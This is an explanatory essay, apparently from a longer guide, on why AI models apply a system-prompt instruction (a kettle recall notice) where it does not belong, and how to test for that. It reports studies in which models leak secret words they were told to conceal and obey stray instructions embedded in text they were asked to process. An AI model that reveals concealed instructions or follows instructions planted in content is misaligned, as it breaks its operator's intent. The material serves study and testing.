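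### What the rates mean in 100,000 conversations

Two per cent matters here because almost nobody who writes to the shop owns a K2. If 1% of 100,000 conversations are on-topic, the assistant should mention the recall in 1,000 of them and leave it out of the other 99,000.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 99% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 8% |
| d′ | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| c | 0.20 | −0.46 |
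| Wanted mentions | 950 | 990 |
| K2 customers not told | 50 | 10 |
| Unwanted mentions | 1,980 | 7,920 |

Even under wording A, about two thirds of the customers who hear about the recall have no use for it, and under wording B the share is nearly nine in ten. Switching from A to B reaches 40 more K2 customers but sends 5,940 more unwanted notices, or roughly 149 for each extra customer. That is too many if the kettle has a faulty lid, but the shop may reasonably choose B if the kettle starts fires.

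The same two-curve model gives a rough idea of what a more cautious wording could do. Suppose the shop wants a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or 99 unwanted mentions. If d′ stays at 3.70, the hit rate falls to about 73%, and some 270 K2 customers don't get the notice. To keep the 95% hit rate as well, the shop would need a d′ of about 4.74. Making the notice more or less emphatic therefore only reduces one error by increasing the other. To reach both rates, the shop needs something that helps the assistant tell the queries apart.

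### How many off-topic queries to test

People often check a new instruction by trying about twenty unrelated questions and looking for odd answers. Under wording A, which has a 2% false alarm rate, a test of twenty questions would produce no unwanted recall notices about two times in three. The shop would then release a prompt that produces nearly 2,000 of them per 100,000 conversations.

For a run with no leaks, the calculation is short. If the true leak rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the shop needs enough trials that a rate of 0.1% would produce a clean run no more than 5% of the time:

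0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Kaur gives the same figure, and 299 trials for a limit of 1%. After n clean trials, the upper limit is about 3/n, an approximation she credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). A smaller test is much less informative than it looks, since 520 trials will all be clean 59% of the time when the true rate is 0.1%.

One leak doesn't mean the line has failed, but establishing the same limit then takes about 4,750 trials. The shop should set the number of trials in advance rather than keep testing until the result looks good. On-topic testing needs far fewer queries because the shop isn't trying to rule out a rare event. With 200 queries, a measured hit rate of 95% is accurate to within about 3 percentage points.

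A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models that typically had no failures in 2,000 runs, so those runs couldn't show whether further training had made failures rarer. The paper's method is to make the failure artificially common, measure how often it occurs, and calculate the original rate from that. This requires control over the model's internal output scores, which a business that rents its model usually doesn't have. For failures much rarer than 0.1%, such a business will learn more from monitoring live conversations.

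The 2,995 trials also have to be independent, and repeated answers to one question aren't. If the assistant doesn't leak on the Sunday question the first time, it probably won't the next nine times. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard formula, dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per query and ρ is the correlation between them. With 300 queries and ten answers each, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about 545 if it is 0.5. She treats the adjusted number as a rough guide when there are no failures, but correlation does reduce the effective number of answers. Answers to paraphrases of one question aren't independent either. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, cites evidence that allowing for repeats can more than triple the margin of error that people usually report.

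The shop should ask 3,000 different off-topic questions once each to put an upper bound on the false alarm rate. It should also ask a few dozen borderline questions ten or twenty times each to learn how erratic the assistant is.

### Does rewording change discriminability or only the criterion?

The numbers in the kettle example were chosen so that the more forceful wording changed c but not d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether real system prompts show the same pattern, but their evidence on over-application is indirect because they measured refusals of unsafe requests rather than mentions of a subject.

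Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), an explicit one stated when it applied, and the clearest also gave a fallback for uncertain cases. Each combination of family and level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. They tested the prompts on 13 models, keeping the users' requests the same for each model while the prompt changed. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

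The measure of effect size is partial η², the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after the variation due to the other factors is set aside. The analysis was repeated on two narrower sets of results because the models hadn't all received the same requests.

| Models and requests | Prompt family: c | Prompt family: d′ | Clarity: c | Clarity: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | .286 | .080 | .188 | .014 |
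| Ten open-weight models, 850 requests | .360 | .063 | .260 | .002 |
| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | .215 | .060 | .098 | .013 |

In every version, the prompt had a larger effect on how readily the models refused (c) than on how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones (d′). As the prompts became clearer, the average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, meaning the models refused more readily, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The effect of clarity on d′ was never statistically significant. The choice of model had a large effect on d′ (partial η² = .914).

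The contrast between families is smaller in raw units. The average c differed by 0.25 between the "refuse" and "answer" prompts, and the average d′ by 0.21 between the "answer" and "evidence" prompts. Changes in d′ are also harder to detect, because the same sampling noise in the two rates moves d′ about twice as far as c. The consistency across models is more convincing. All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts, whereas the direction of the difference in d′ varied by model.

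The results have other limitations. The three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) received only 28 to 30 requests, and the shared set of 28 contained just eight unsafe ones, so the figures are weak evidence about any one of those models. The automated judge agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 answers, or 68.6%. It did better on refusals, matching 18 of the 21 the rater identified, and the signal detection analysis depends only on refusals. But only one person rated the answers, and all 105 came from the frontier models.

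The refusal result may not carry over to an instruction about one subject. Models are already trained to recognize unsafe requests, so a clearer prompt may add little. But training doesn't tell a model which customers the shop wants to warn about the K2. A scope clause would supply that information, which the assistant otherwise has to guess, so it could raise d′ even though Gupta and Tanwisuth's explicit conditions did not. Extra emphasis supplies no such information, so the refusal results are a better guide to its effect. Either way, a shop that sees fewer leaks after adding a clause should check the hit rate before concluding that the assistant has become better at distinguishing when the instruction applies.

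### Testing the same directive both ways

A weakness of separate lists of on-topic and off-topic queries is that they can differ in more than subject. For example, the off-topic queries may be shorter or calmer. *IBBench-Light* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using matched pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair use the same record, such as an email, which contains a reference code and a directive like "Reply with the codeword COBALT-17." One request asks the model to apply the directive, so the correct answer is COBALT-17. The other asks only for the reference code, so the model should not apply the directive. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are correct, so a model that always applies the directive scores zero, as does a model that never applies it.

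Zhou and colleagues ran 144 pairs of requests on each of four small models. The best, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, correctly answered 132 of the requests to apply the directive and 109 of the requests to leave it alone. The average is 83.7%, but the model got both answers right for only 97 pairs, or 67.4%. It never got both answers in a pair wrong, so 97 is the lowest number possible given the two separate scores.

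Only 15 of Qwen's 35 failures on the "leave alone" side contained the directive's answer. The rest were other mistakes, including badly formatted replies. A Phi model also wrongly gave the directive's answer 15 times, but it completed only two pairs. In a later run, Zhou and colleagues changed only the setting that controls when Phi's software stops generating text, and the number of correct pairs rose from 0 to 62. Without a record of such settings, a tester could easily mistake a software fault for a failure to follow instructions.

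The study's conditions differ from those of over-application. The directive was in the user's message rather than a system prompt, the request told the model whether to apply it, and the models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. A K2 customer doesn't tell the assistant whether to apply the recall notice, so the assistant has to infer this from the subject of the conversation.

The shop can still use the design. It could pair "My K2 kettle smells of burning, what should I do?" with "My K2 toaster smells of burning, what should I do?", and "Can I return my K2?" with "Can I return my hairdryer?" At wording A's rates of 95% and 98% correct, pairing barely changes the overall score, since both answers would be correct in between 93% and 95% of pairs. Pairs are more useful for explaining individual failures. If the assistant sends the recall notice to the toaster's owner but not to someone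 whose toaster won't start, the shop has learned that a burning smell is enough to trigger the notice, and it has a pair of questions to retest after rewriting the instruction.

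## Why a subject named in the prompt colours unrelated answers

The K2 line doesn't tell the assistant to dwell on safety certificates when a customer asks for a wedding present. If it does so anyway, the cause may simply be the words in the line rather than a misapplied instruction. The words in a model's input affect what it writes whether or not any rule calls for them, and "recalled", "refund" and "stop using it" are in the input for every question.

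Most of the evidence for this comes from two-sentence prompts and secret words rather than operators' instructions, so it bears on over-application only indirectly.

### How earlier words reach later ones

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each one using a mechanism called attention. At every position in the text, the model computes a weight for each earlier position and takes in information from it in proportion to that weight. Components called attention heads do this many times in parallel. So when the assistant writes the fourth word of its answer about Sunday, it can take in information from the customer's question, its own first three words and the recall notice. Training teaches a model to give irrelevant text little weight, but that text still has some influence on the answer.

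In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested how unrelated text in a prompt affects a model's next word. They asked five models short questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, preceded by either an unrelated fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa") or a single random word, such as "Promotion". All five models gave "Ottawa" or "Promotion" a higher probability of being the next word than when the question stood alone, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100. Niu and colleagues call this effect contextual entrainment.

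These words typically started with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Even after a hundredfold rise, the model would write a word at the lower end of that range only about once in a thousand attempts.

The effect depends on a small part of the model. When Niu and colleagues switched off between 3% and 10% of the attention heads, it largely disappeared. They thought different kinds of question involved mostly different heads, whereas Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found a set that many kinds share. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) proposes a "mixed-circuit account". Whether the heads are shared matters to companies that build models, but a shop that rents one can't switch off its heads and can only change the text it gives the model.

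### What makes a line salient

Salience is how strongly a line in a prompt affects the output because of its position, emphasis, repetition or distinctiveness. A line can be highly salient even if it is irrelevant to the question.

The most direct evidence is for emphasis. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only which words in test questions were in capitals. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, putting the words that held the answer in capitals raised the attention on them by about 2 percentage points. Capitals drew attention in all seven ordinary text models they tested, and accuracy rose by as much as 9 points. Accuracy fell when they emphasised the surrounding text and left the answer in lower case, which is closer to the case of a recall notice that begins with "IMPORTANT" and sits above a question about Sunday.

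However, alternating capitals (lIkE tHiS) drew the most attention and made the answers worse, so more attention to text doesn't mean a model makes better use of it. Capitals barely affected the two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. "IMPORTANT" may therefore matter less for a shop whose assistant reasons before replying, though two models are weak evidence for this.

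The evidence on position is less consistent. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reviews several studies. In one, models used information at the beginning or end of the text best and information in the middle worst. In another, they favoured earlier instructions, and a third found that some models favour early text and others late text. All three studies concern text that the model was supposed to use, so it is only a guess that moving the K2 line to the middle of the prompt might reduce its unwanted influence. The model might then also overlook the line when answering K2 owners.

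A longer prompt could make the model mention the recall more or less often in unrelated answers. Jo tested a ten-line prompt that told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in four steps, using a trick question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. (The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive.) The model was right in all 20 trials. With the same four steps inside a product's real prompt of more than 60 lines, it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the errors to lines such as "Lead with specifics", which led the model to answer before it had reasoned, so the prompt's length may not have been the cause. The experiment shows that surrounding text can weaken an instruction. In a long prompt, that text might weaken the recall notice or a clause that limits the notice to K2 owners.

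The effect of repetition is mostly a matter of conjecture. Niu and colleagues detected an effect from a single occurrence of a word, and five mentions of the K2 would plausibly have more effect than one. They also found that false statements, such as one saying that bananas are green inside, had a stronger effect than true ones. This may mean that surprising text is more salient, which would count as distinctiveness.

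### Semantic leakage

A word can also influence an answer that never repeats it. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. When they asked GPT-4o to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", it wrote "school bus driver". In another completion, a man who likes koalas had eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. When a prompt described a woman who got cold feet before speaking, the model wrote that she hurt her ankle the next day, so even the literal meaning of an idiom can leak.

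Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts of this kind and tested 13 models from the GPT and Llama families. Each prompt had a control without the irrelevant idea. For the koalas, the control was simply "His favorite food is". They then compared the meaning of three texts: the idea itself ("koalas"), the completion written with it in the prompt, and the completion written without it. A comparison scores 1 if the completion written with koalas in the prompt is closer in meaning to "koalas", 0 if the control completion is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. The average score is the Leak-Rate:

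Leak-Rate = (comparisons where the test completion is closer + ½ × ties) / all comparisons

As in the shop's paired test for slant, no effect means an even split, so a Leak-Rate of 50% indicates no leakage. If the unaffected answers split evenly, a Leak-Rate of 78% means that about 56% of answers leaked, because 56% plus half of the remaining 44% is 78%.

All 13 models scored well above 50%, ranging from 61% to 86% depending on the model and which of three automatic similarity measures Gonen and colleagues used. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also judged a sample. For the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of about 67%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic measures. The software that compares meanings may therefore exaggerate the effect, but it doesn't account for all of it.

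Five of the Llama models came in two versions, one trained only to continue text and one trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version leaked more in every pair. On one measure, the gap was widest for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where leakage rose from 69.6% to 78.1% with instruction tuning. It was narrowest for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where the rise from 70.4% to 71.5% was not statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning rewards more specific answers, such as "eucalyptus leaves" rather than "pizza". They didn't test this explanation, and they had no untuned GPT models to compare. A shop's assistant almost certainly runs on an instruction-tuned model.

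These rates overstate what a shop should expect, because Gonen and colleagues chose ideas with strong associations and placed them directly before the sentence to complete. In many of their examples, the model may also be making a reasonable guess about what a man is like from the one fact it has. For instance, a man who mentions koalas might well be joking about eucalyptus. If that were the whole explanation, a recall notice would be fairly harmless, since it describes a kettle and contains no information about the customer.

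Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested that reading by attributing the preference to a different person. For example, a prompt says that Henry likes koalas, and the model has to complete a sentence about Michael's favourite food. They tested 246 ideas on eight small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model's leak rate was still well above 50%, and four of the nine leaked more when the preference belonged to someone else than when both statements were about the same person.

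Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in guesses about gender. When someone walked down a street, the models guessed that the person was female 14.2% of the time. When the person walked past a cosmetics shop, or near something else that people associate with women, the figure rose to 34.8%. Across all the stereotyped subjects, male and female, being near the subject shifted the guesses 73% as much as engaging with it did. So a subject can affect the answer without having any link to the person in question. The researchers kept the prompts to a sentence or two, though, because longer texts contain many other influences.

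### Secret words in a system prompt

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, came closer to an operator's situation by putting the irrelevant subject, a secret word such as "violin" or "patience", in the system prompt. They told the model not to mention or hint at the word, then asked it for a short story of five to eight paragraphs. They used 15 words and seven models.

In the test for leaks, a model read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that went with a particular word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was usually the same one that had written the stories, and it saw each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first story.

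No story contained the secret word, but many revealed it. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, where 50% means no detectable leak.

| Model | Story | Story, with an order to avoid the theme | Story, with the secret in the user's message | Long joke | Essay | Short joke |
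|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 88.6 | 56.7 | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 79.5 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 93.6 | 70.0 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 86.9 | 71.9 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 55.5 | 43.3 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

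In a harder test, the guesser saw one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word. It named Opus's word in 14 of 30 trials and GPT-5.4's in one.

GPT-5.4's score of 41.9% means the guesser chose the wrong story more often than chance. Holtzman and West count this as a leak in reverse, because the secret still affected the story. That is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than for the top four models. Opus scored 43.3% when it read GPT-5.4's stories, and DeepSeek scored exactly 50%. Gemini's score of 44.6% is closer to chance than GPT-5.4's.

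The other scores are also less precise than they look. Fifteen words make 105 pairs, so the 420 judgements reported for most models work out to four per pair. Each score therefore seems to rest on a single story per word, so the judgements are far from independent. More reassuringly, the top four models also scored above 50% with two other sets of 15 words.

One of those sets consisted of nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, such as "pair", "panel" and "banker". The top four models scored 60% to 70% on these, compared with 71% to 79% on the original words. Holtzman and West attribute the difference to the random nouns having less distinctive meanings. By that reasoning, an instruction about a kettle recall is probably more likely to leak into unrelated answers than one about standard delivery times.

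Holtzman and West also tried a stronger instruction, telling the model to avoid any theme, imagery or wording that someone might associate with the secret. The stories still weren't neutral. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives off at over ninety. For every model except DeepSeek, the guesser now chose the wrong story most of the time. It was right only 8.8% of the time for GPT-5.4, which is as informative as being right 91.2% of the time, because anyone who knows about the instruction can reverse the guess. The instruction did hide the exact word, which the guesser named in only 2 of 210 trials.

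Sonnet revealed its secret by avoiding it. Under the same instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse when the secret was something else. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. An assistant told not to mention the K2 might likewise leave kettles out of a list of wedding presents that would normally include one.

Every model leaked more when the secret was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt, although the difference was tiny for Opus. This may help explain why conversations that change subject are difficult. Once a customer has asked about her K2 kettle, the kettle is in her messages as well as in the shop's system prompt, and both may affect the answer about Sunday.

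Larger models tended to leak more in Holtzman and West's tests. They detected no leak in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but a 70-billion-parameter version scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59% with 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% with 12 and 27 billion. *Can You Keep a Secret?* also cites *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) for the same pattern.

Small models can still leak. Chen and colleagues measured clear leakage in Llama models of the same two small sizes and generations, using their short prompts. If Holtzman and West followed their usual procedure, the small models also had to guess from their own stories, so a low score could reflect poor guessing. Liu and Chu's findings in four families of models could reconcile the effect of size with contextual entrainment. The larger models were less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but the sentence had more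 effect on the likelihood of other responses. A shop that moves to a larger model may therefore see fewer stray mentions of the K2 but more slanted answers, which are harder to notice.

Holtzman and West also told the models to focus on a second word instead of the secret. Llama 4's stories then showed no detectable trace of the secret, but the guesser could match them to the second word 71% of the time. The shift was partial in Opus and DeepSeek and absent in Sonnet. Holtzman and West hypothesize that a secret dominates when the prompt contains little else, and that a longer and richer prompt might hide it among other influences. If they are right, their figures are too high for a shop whose prompt also covers opening hours, delivery and tone of voice.

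### Which replies are most at risk

Short jokes showed no leak in any of the five models tested on them, probably because a short joke involves very few choices. Opus, for example, produced the same joke, about atoms that make up everything, for 11 of the 15 secrets. Jokes with several paragraphs of setup did leak the secret, most clearly those from Sonnet and DeepSeek.

The number of acceptable answers to a request seems to matter, as length alone doesn't explain the difference between stories and essays. The essays averaged about 380 words and the stories about 450, yet Llama 4 was the only model whose essays leaked clearly. The models were free to choose a topic, and Llama 4 wrote about the power of live music when the secret was "violin". Holtzman and West think the fixed five-paragraph structure left the other models less room. Gonen and colleagues found leaks even in completions of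 only a few words, where almost any food or job would have fitted.

If so, the answer about Sunday hours is unlikely to be slanted, because the shop's prompt contains the one correct answer and the assistant only has to state it. The wedding present is much riskier, because the assistant has to choose which products to suggest, which qualities to praise and what order to put them in. Where the options are about equally good, a recall notice could affect any of those choices. A message for a housewarming card leaves the assistant even more to decide. This is an inference from stories, jokes and essays, so a shop should check it on its own assistant.

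If nine tenths of the off-topic test queries ask for a fact and the rest are open requests, a strong slant in the answers to the open requests will barely move the average. The shop should therefore report slant separately for the two kinds of query, and include enough open requests to measure the slant in them.

Short factual answers can be affected too. In an example from Niu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model correctly continued a sentence about which continent Greece is on, but putting the single word "Asia" in front was enough to distract it. The model was small and had no instruction training, but the question had only one right answer.

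### Irrelevant prompts and correct answers

A system prompt can affect an answer even when the prompt's subject or theme doesn't appear in it. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that were unrelated to a test but changed how well a model did on it. A language model wrote 24 candidates about topics like rituals and personas, and a filter removed any that used words connected with the test. The researchers kept the five best, had the model write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. They ran the search for four models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

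The largest model averaged 73% across seven tests with these prompts. It averaged 68% with prompts that an existing method had tuned to each test, and 60% with the best general-purpose prompt. On the three smaller models, the unrelated prompts did about as well as the best alternative. The effects could also be harmful. A prompt found for medical questions left one model with 14% on school maths problems, compared with 90% under a prompt found for those problems. (The medical questions were multiple choice, so perhaps the prompt led the model to answer in the wrong format.)

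Semantic leakage does not explain all of this. Batorski and colleagues also tried prompts made mostly of gibberish, which has no theme to leak. On one difficult science test, these prompts raised the largest model's accuracy as much as the readable prompts did. The few English words in them specified the form of the answer, and those words may have caused the improvement.

Another of their results does look like leakage. They searched for prompts that would make models choose option A in multiple-choice tests, and told the prompt-writing model to use themes of being first. With such a prompt, the largest model chose A more than 99% of the time on the science test, compared with 92% when directly ordered to pick the first answer and only 57% with gibberish. Coming first and choosing the first option are related by association, though, much as yellow is related to school buses.

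An ordinary line about kettles is unlikely to have such large effects. The researchers tried up to 96 prompts in each search and kept the best one, and most of these worked poorly on other models and tests. But a shop that adds the K2 line should still check that the assistant's off-topic answers are correct, as well as that they don't mention kettles. The line could make an answer about delivery charges worse even if the answer never mentions kettles.

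### Why slant is easier to explain than replacement

Association can easily explain the reply about safety certificates. When the assistant chooses what to say about a toaster or a set of glasses, the prompt's words about faults and refunds can influence the choice even if no instruction applies. Association may also explain why stored facts about users shifted the tone of answers in *OP-Bench*.

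Semantic leakage is a much less convincing explanation when a customer asks about Sunday opening hours and receives a recall notice. In nearly all the examples of semantic leakage, the model still does what the prompt asks. Eucalyptus leaves are an odd favourite food, but they do answer a question about food. When Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, it gave them one for blueberry pancakes. Holtzman and West's models wrote the stories they were asked for. The recall notice does not give the customer the opening hours, and Grok's paragraph on farm attacks did not analyse the video about a piglet.

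Contextual entrainment comes a little closer to explaining this behaviour, because it can favour a whole sentence as well as a single word. Liu and Chu found that after a model reads "Paris is part of France", it becomes more likely to answer with that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in. But a sentence can become much more likely and still be a very unlikely answer, and the effect was weaker in larger models. Entrainment could produce an occasional stray mention of the K2, but it doesn't easily explain why an assistant would give the full notice to one customer after another.

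The K2 line also differs from "He likes koalas" because it is an instruction, and its wording covers every customer. An assistant that answers the Sunday question with the recall notice may be following that wording. If so, its mistake is in how it decided that the line applied.

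## How a model decides whether an instruction applies

An instruction such as "If a customer mentions the K2, tell them to stop using it" requires a model to read the rule, test the condition against the customer's message, and choose what to write. When an assistant answers an unrelated question about Sunday with a K2 recall notice, the mistake could have happened at any of these steps.

The shop's real line is harder to follow because it has no condition. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, grades a conditional instruction by having a language model split it into a yes/no question that checks the condition and a main constraint that applies if the answer is yes. For the line about customers who mention the K2, the question would be "Does the customer mention the K2?" The shop's two sentences contain only the main constraint, so the assistant has to supply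 the question.

### How each step can fail

The assistant may misread the rule by applying a condition that the shop didn't intend. If it takes the wording literally and checks only whether the person is a customer, it will give the recall notice to the person asking about Sunday, even if it makes no other mistake.

A written condition helps only if the model takes it into account, which becomes less likely as rules accumulate. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of an adventure game and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring specific text under a specific condition. They then sent messages that triggered the rules. The five models they tested followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number grew. The test included no conflicting instructions or long conversations. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.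 The pass rates also don't distinguish between rules that a model missed and rules that it applied at the wrong time.

**Testing the condition.** The assistant may ask the right question and get the wrong answer. Pulipaka and colleagues sorted their cases of leaked user facts by how the query resembled the stored fact, and three of their patterns would be easy to reproduce in the shop:

- The query repeats a phrase from the stored fact (a mean failure rate of 52.5%). A customer might ask, "Do you recall what I ordered last time?"
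- A broad theme connects the two (47.4%). A customer might ask how to make a kitchen safe for a toddler.
- The query concerns someone else in a similar situation, and the model applies the user's details to that person (45.1%). A customer might ask about her mother's kettle, which is a different make.

These rates, like the benchmark's overall figures, come from queries that the researchers selected because models failed on them.

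A model can wrongly decide that an instruction's condition is met because the action would be useful. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a system that looks up rules for a model and guards against this error by having a separate judge see each rule's condition but not its action. The judge must also not treat a similar topic as enough, and must answer "no" when the condition is ambiguous. The shop's assistant, by contrast, sees the customer's complaint about a hairdryer together with the words "offer a refund". A refund might well help her, so the assistant could decide that the recall instruction applies even though her complaint has nothing to do with the recall.

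The assistant can judge correctly whether an instruction applies and still act wrongly. It may recognize that the customer doesn't own a K2 and add the warning anyway, or recognize that she does own one, give her the warning, and fail to answer her question about Sunday. A tester who sees only the reply can't tell whether the assistant made the wrong judgement or made the right one and then acted wrongly.

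### Finding the test inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can try to separate its judgement about whether an instruction applies from the action it then takes. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) did this in *Test, then Route* with the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model had to supply the next word.

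Thavarasa and Sukumar used a method called activation patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each position in the text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the list from one layer of the second run into the same place in the first run, and let the first run continue. If the answer changes, that layer held information that helps determine it. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information is. Thavarasa and Sukumar copied the list at the last position in the prompt, just before the model writes its answer.

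Two prompts aren't enough, however. Suppose the first prompt ends with 7, so the answer is "dog", and the second ends with 3, so the answer is "cat". If copying a layer from the second run into the first changes "dog" to "cat", the layer may have encoded that the condition fails, or only the word "cat". Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore added two prompts with the rule's outputs swapped. The last two columns of the table show what the model should answer after a layer from each prompt is copied into the first run.

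| Prompt | Output if above 5 | Number | Correct answer | If the layer holds the judgement | If the layer holds the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | dog | 7 | dog | – | – |
| Different number | dog | 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped outputs | cat | 7 | cat | dog | cat |
| Different number and swapped outputs | cat | 3 | dog | cat | dog |

In the English version for Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters and 34 layers, layers 20 to 22 matched the "judgement" column. Copying them from the bottom prompt changed the answer to "cat" at least 97% of the time, but copying them from the prompt with only the outputs swapped never did. The pattern reversed at layer 23, so the model determined whether the condition held before it selected a word.

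Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and ran all three in six languages. In 17 of the 18 combinations, a middle layer met the standard they had set in advance for holding the judgement. The exception was Qwen in Tamil, where copying from the bottom prompt changed the answer 57% of the time, short of the required 60%. They attribute this failure to their rule for selecting the layer, because a slightly earlier layer passed.

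The results would look the same if the middle layers held the number itself, because the first prompt's rule would turn a "3" into "cat". Thavarasa and Sukumar reply that by layer 20, changing the layers at the number's own position no longer affected the answer. This is weak evidence, since the model could have copied the number to the last position by then. They also found a single direction in the layer's activations that distinguished true from false and accounted for 67% of the effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. This is more convincing, but they acknowledge that copying between rules with different thresholds would settle the question, and they didn't run that test.

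They found no equally general mechanism for choosing the action. An adjustment that reliably swapped "dog" and "cat" had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl". If topic instructions work the same way, a researcher might be able to read from the middle layers whether a model had classified the K2 line as relevant, but probably wouldn't find a single mechanism that controls whether it applies instructions in general.

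The result may not extend to the shop's assistant. The three models are small, and the eight worked examples showed them how to apply the rule, whereas the K2 line comes with none. It is also always clear whether a number is greater than 5, but not whether "the thing I bought in March" is a kettle. The paper lists "If the request asks for medical advice, refuse; otherwise answer" among the rules that operators use, but doesn't test it. Its closest test is the number rule with "block" and "allow" as the outputs.

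Thavarasa and Sukumar discarded every item for which the model got any of the four prompts wrong. Their results therefore describe how models follow a rule successfully, whereas over-application is a failure to follow one correctly. The experiment makes it plausible that testing and choosing are separate steps that can fail independently, but it doesn't show which one fails when an assistant over-applies an instruction.

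### Why a model may lean towards applying the line

When an instruction doesn't state when it applies, or it is unclear whether its condition is met, a model's training affects whether it applies the instruction. Developers train models to follow system prompts throughout a conversation. In one method, published in early 2025, Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 system prompts and had a model write about ten user messages for each. Roughly half of the messages conflicted with the prompt's rules, and the rest were compatible with them. They then trained models to prefer GPT-4o's replies to those of a weaker model that broke the rules more often.

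This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's pass rate from 47% to 67% on Mu and colleagues' handwritten tests, and from 62% to 81% on tests with unrelated tasks meant to distract it. But they had added an instruction to stay on task to every system prompt in these tests, so the model was right to stick to the prompt when the user turned to something else. The tests don't measure how often a model applies a rule where it is irrelevant.

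The compatible messages were included partly to stop the model from refusing too much, so the training wasn't entirely one-sided. Still, little in it would teach a model to ignore a valid instruction when the customer has asked about something else. Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers now train for this. Mu and colleagues noted that few developers had shared details of their training data.

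Models also make the opposite mistake of not following instructions that do apply. Mittal's *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that models fail to follow formatting instructions during demanding tasks, even though the instructions are still in the input. It hypothesizes that the task crowds out the instruction, and reports that a reminder just before the answer helped. If this also happens with topic instructions, an assistant might be more likely to add the recall notice to an easy answer about Sunday than to a long explanation of oven wiring. Someone testing only difficult questions could then underestimate over-application.

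### Stray instructions and larger models

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, studied a related situation and found that more capable models were worse at recognising when an instruction doesn't apply. Their test, DistractionIF, gives a model one task, such as translating or summarising a text. The text contains three stray remarks that look like instructions, for example "Output as JSON" left over from some other software. The model should treat these remarks as part of the text and do only the task.

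A reply passes only if it does the task, resists all three stray instructions, and has the right format. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgements for each of several representative models. They tested three arrangements, with the task in the same message as the text, in a later message, or in the system prompt.

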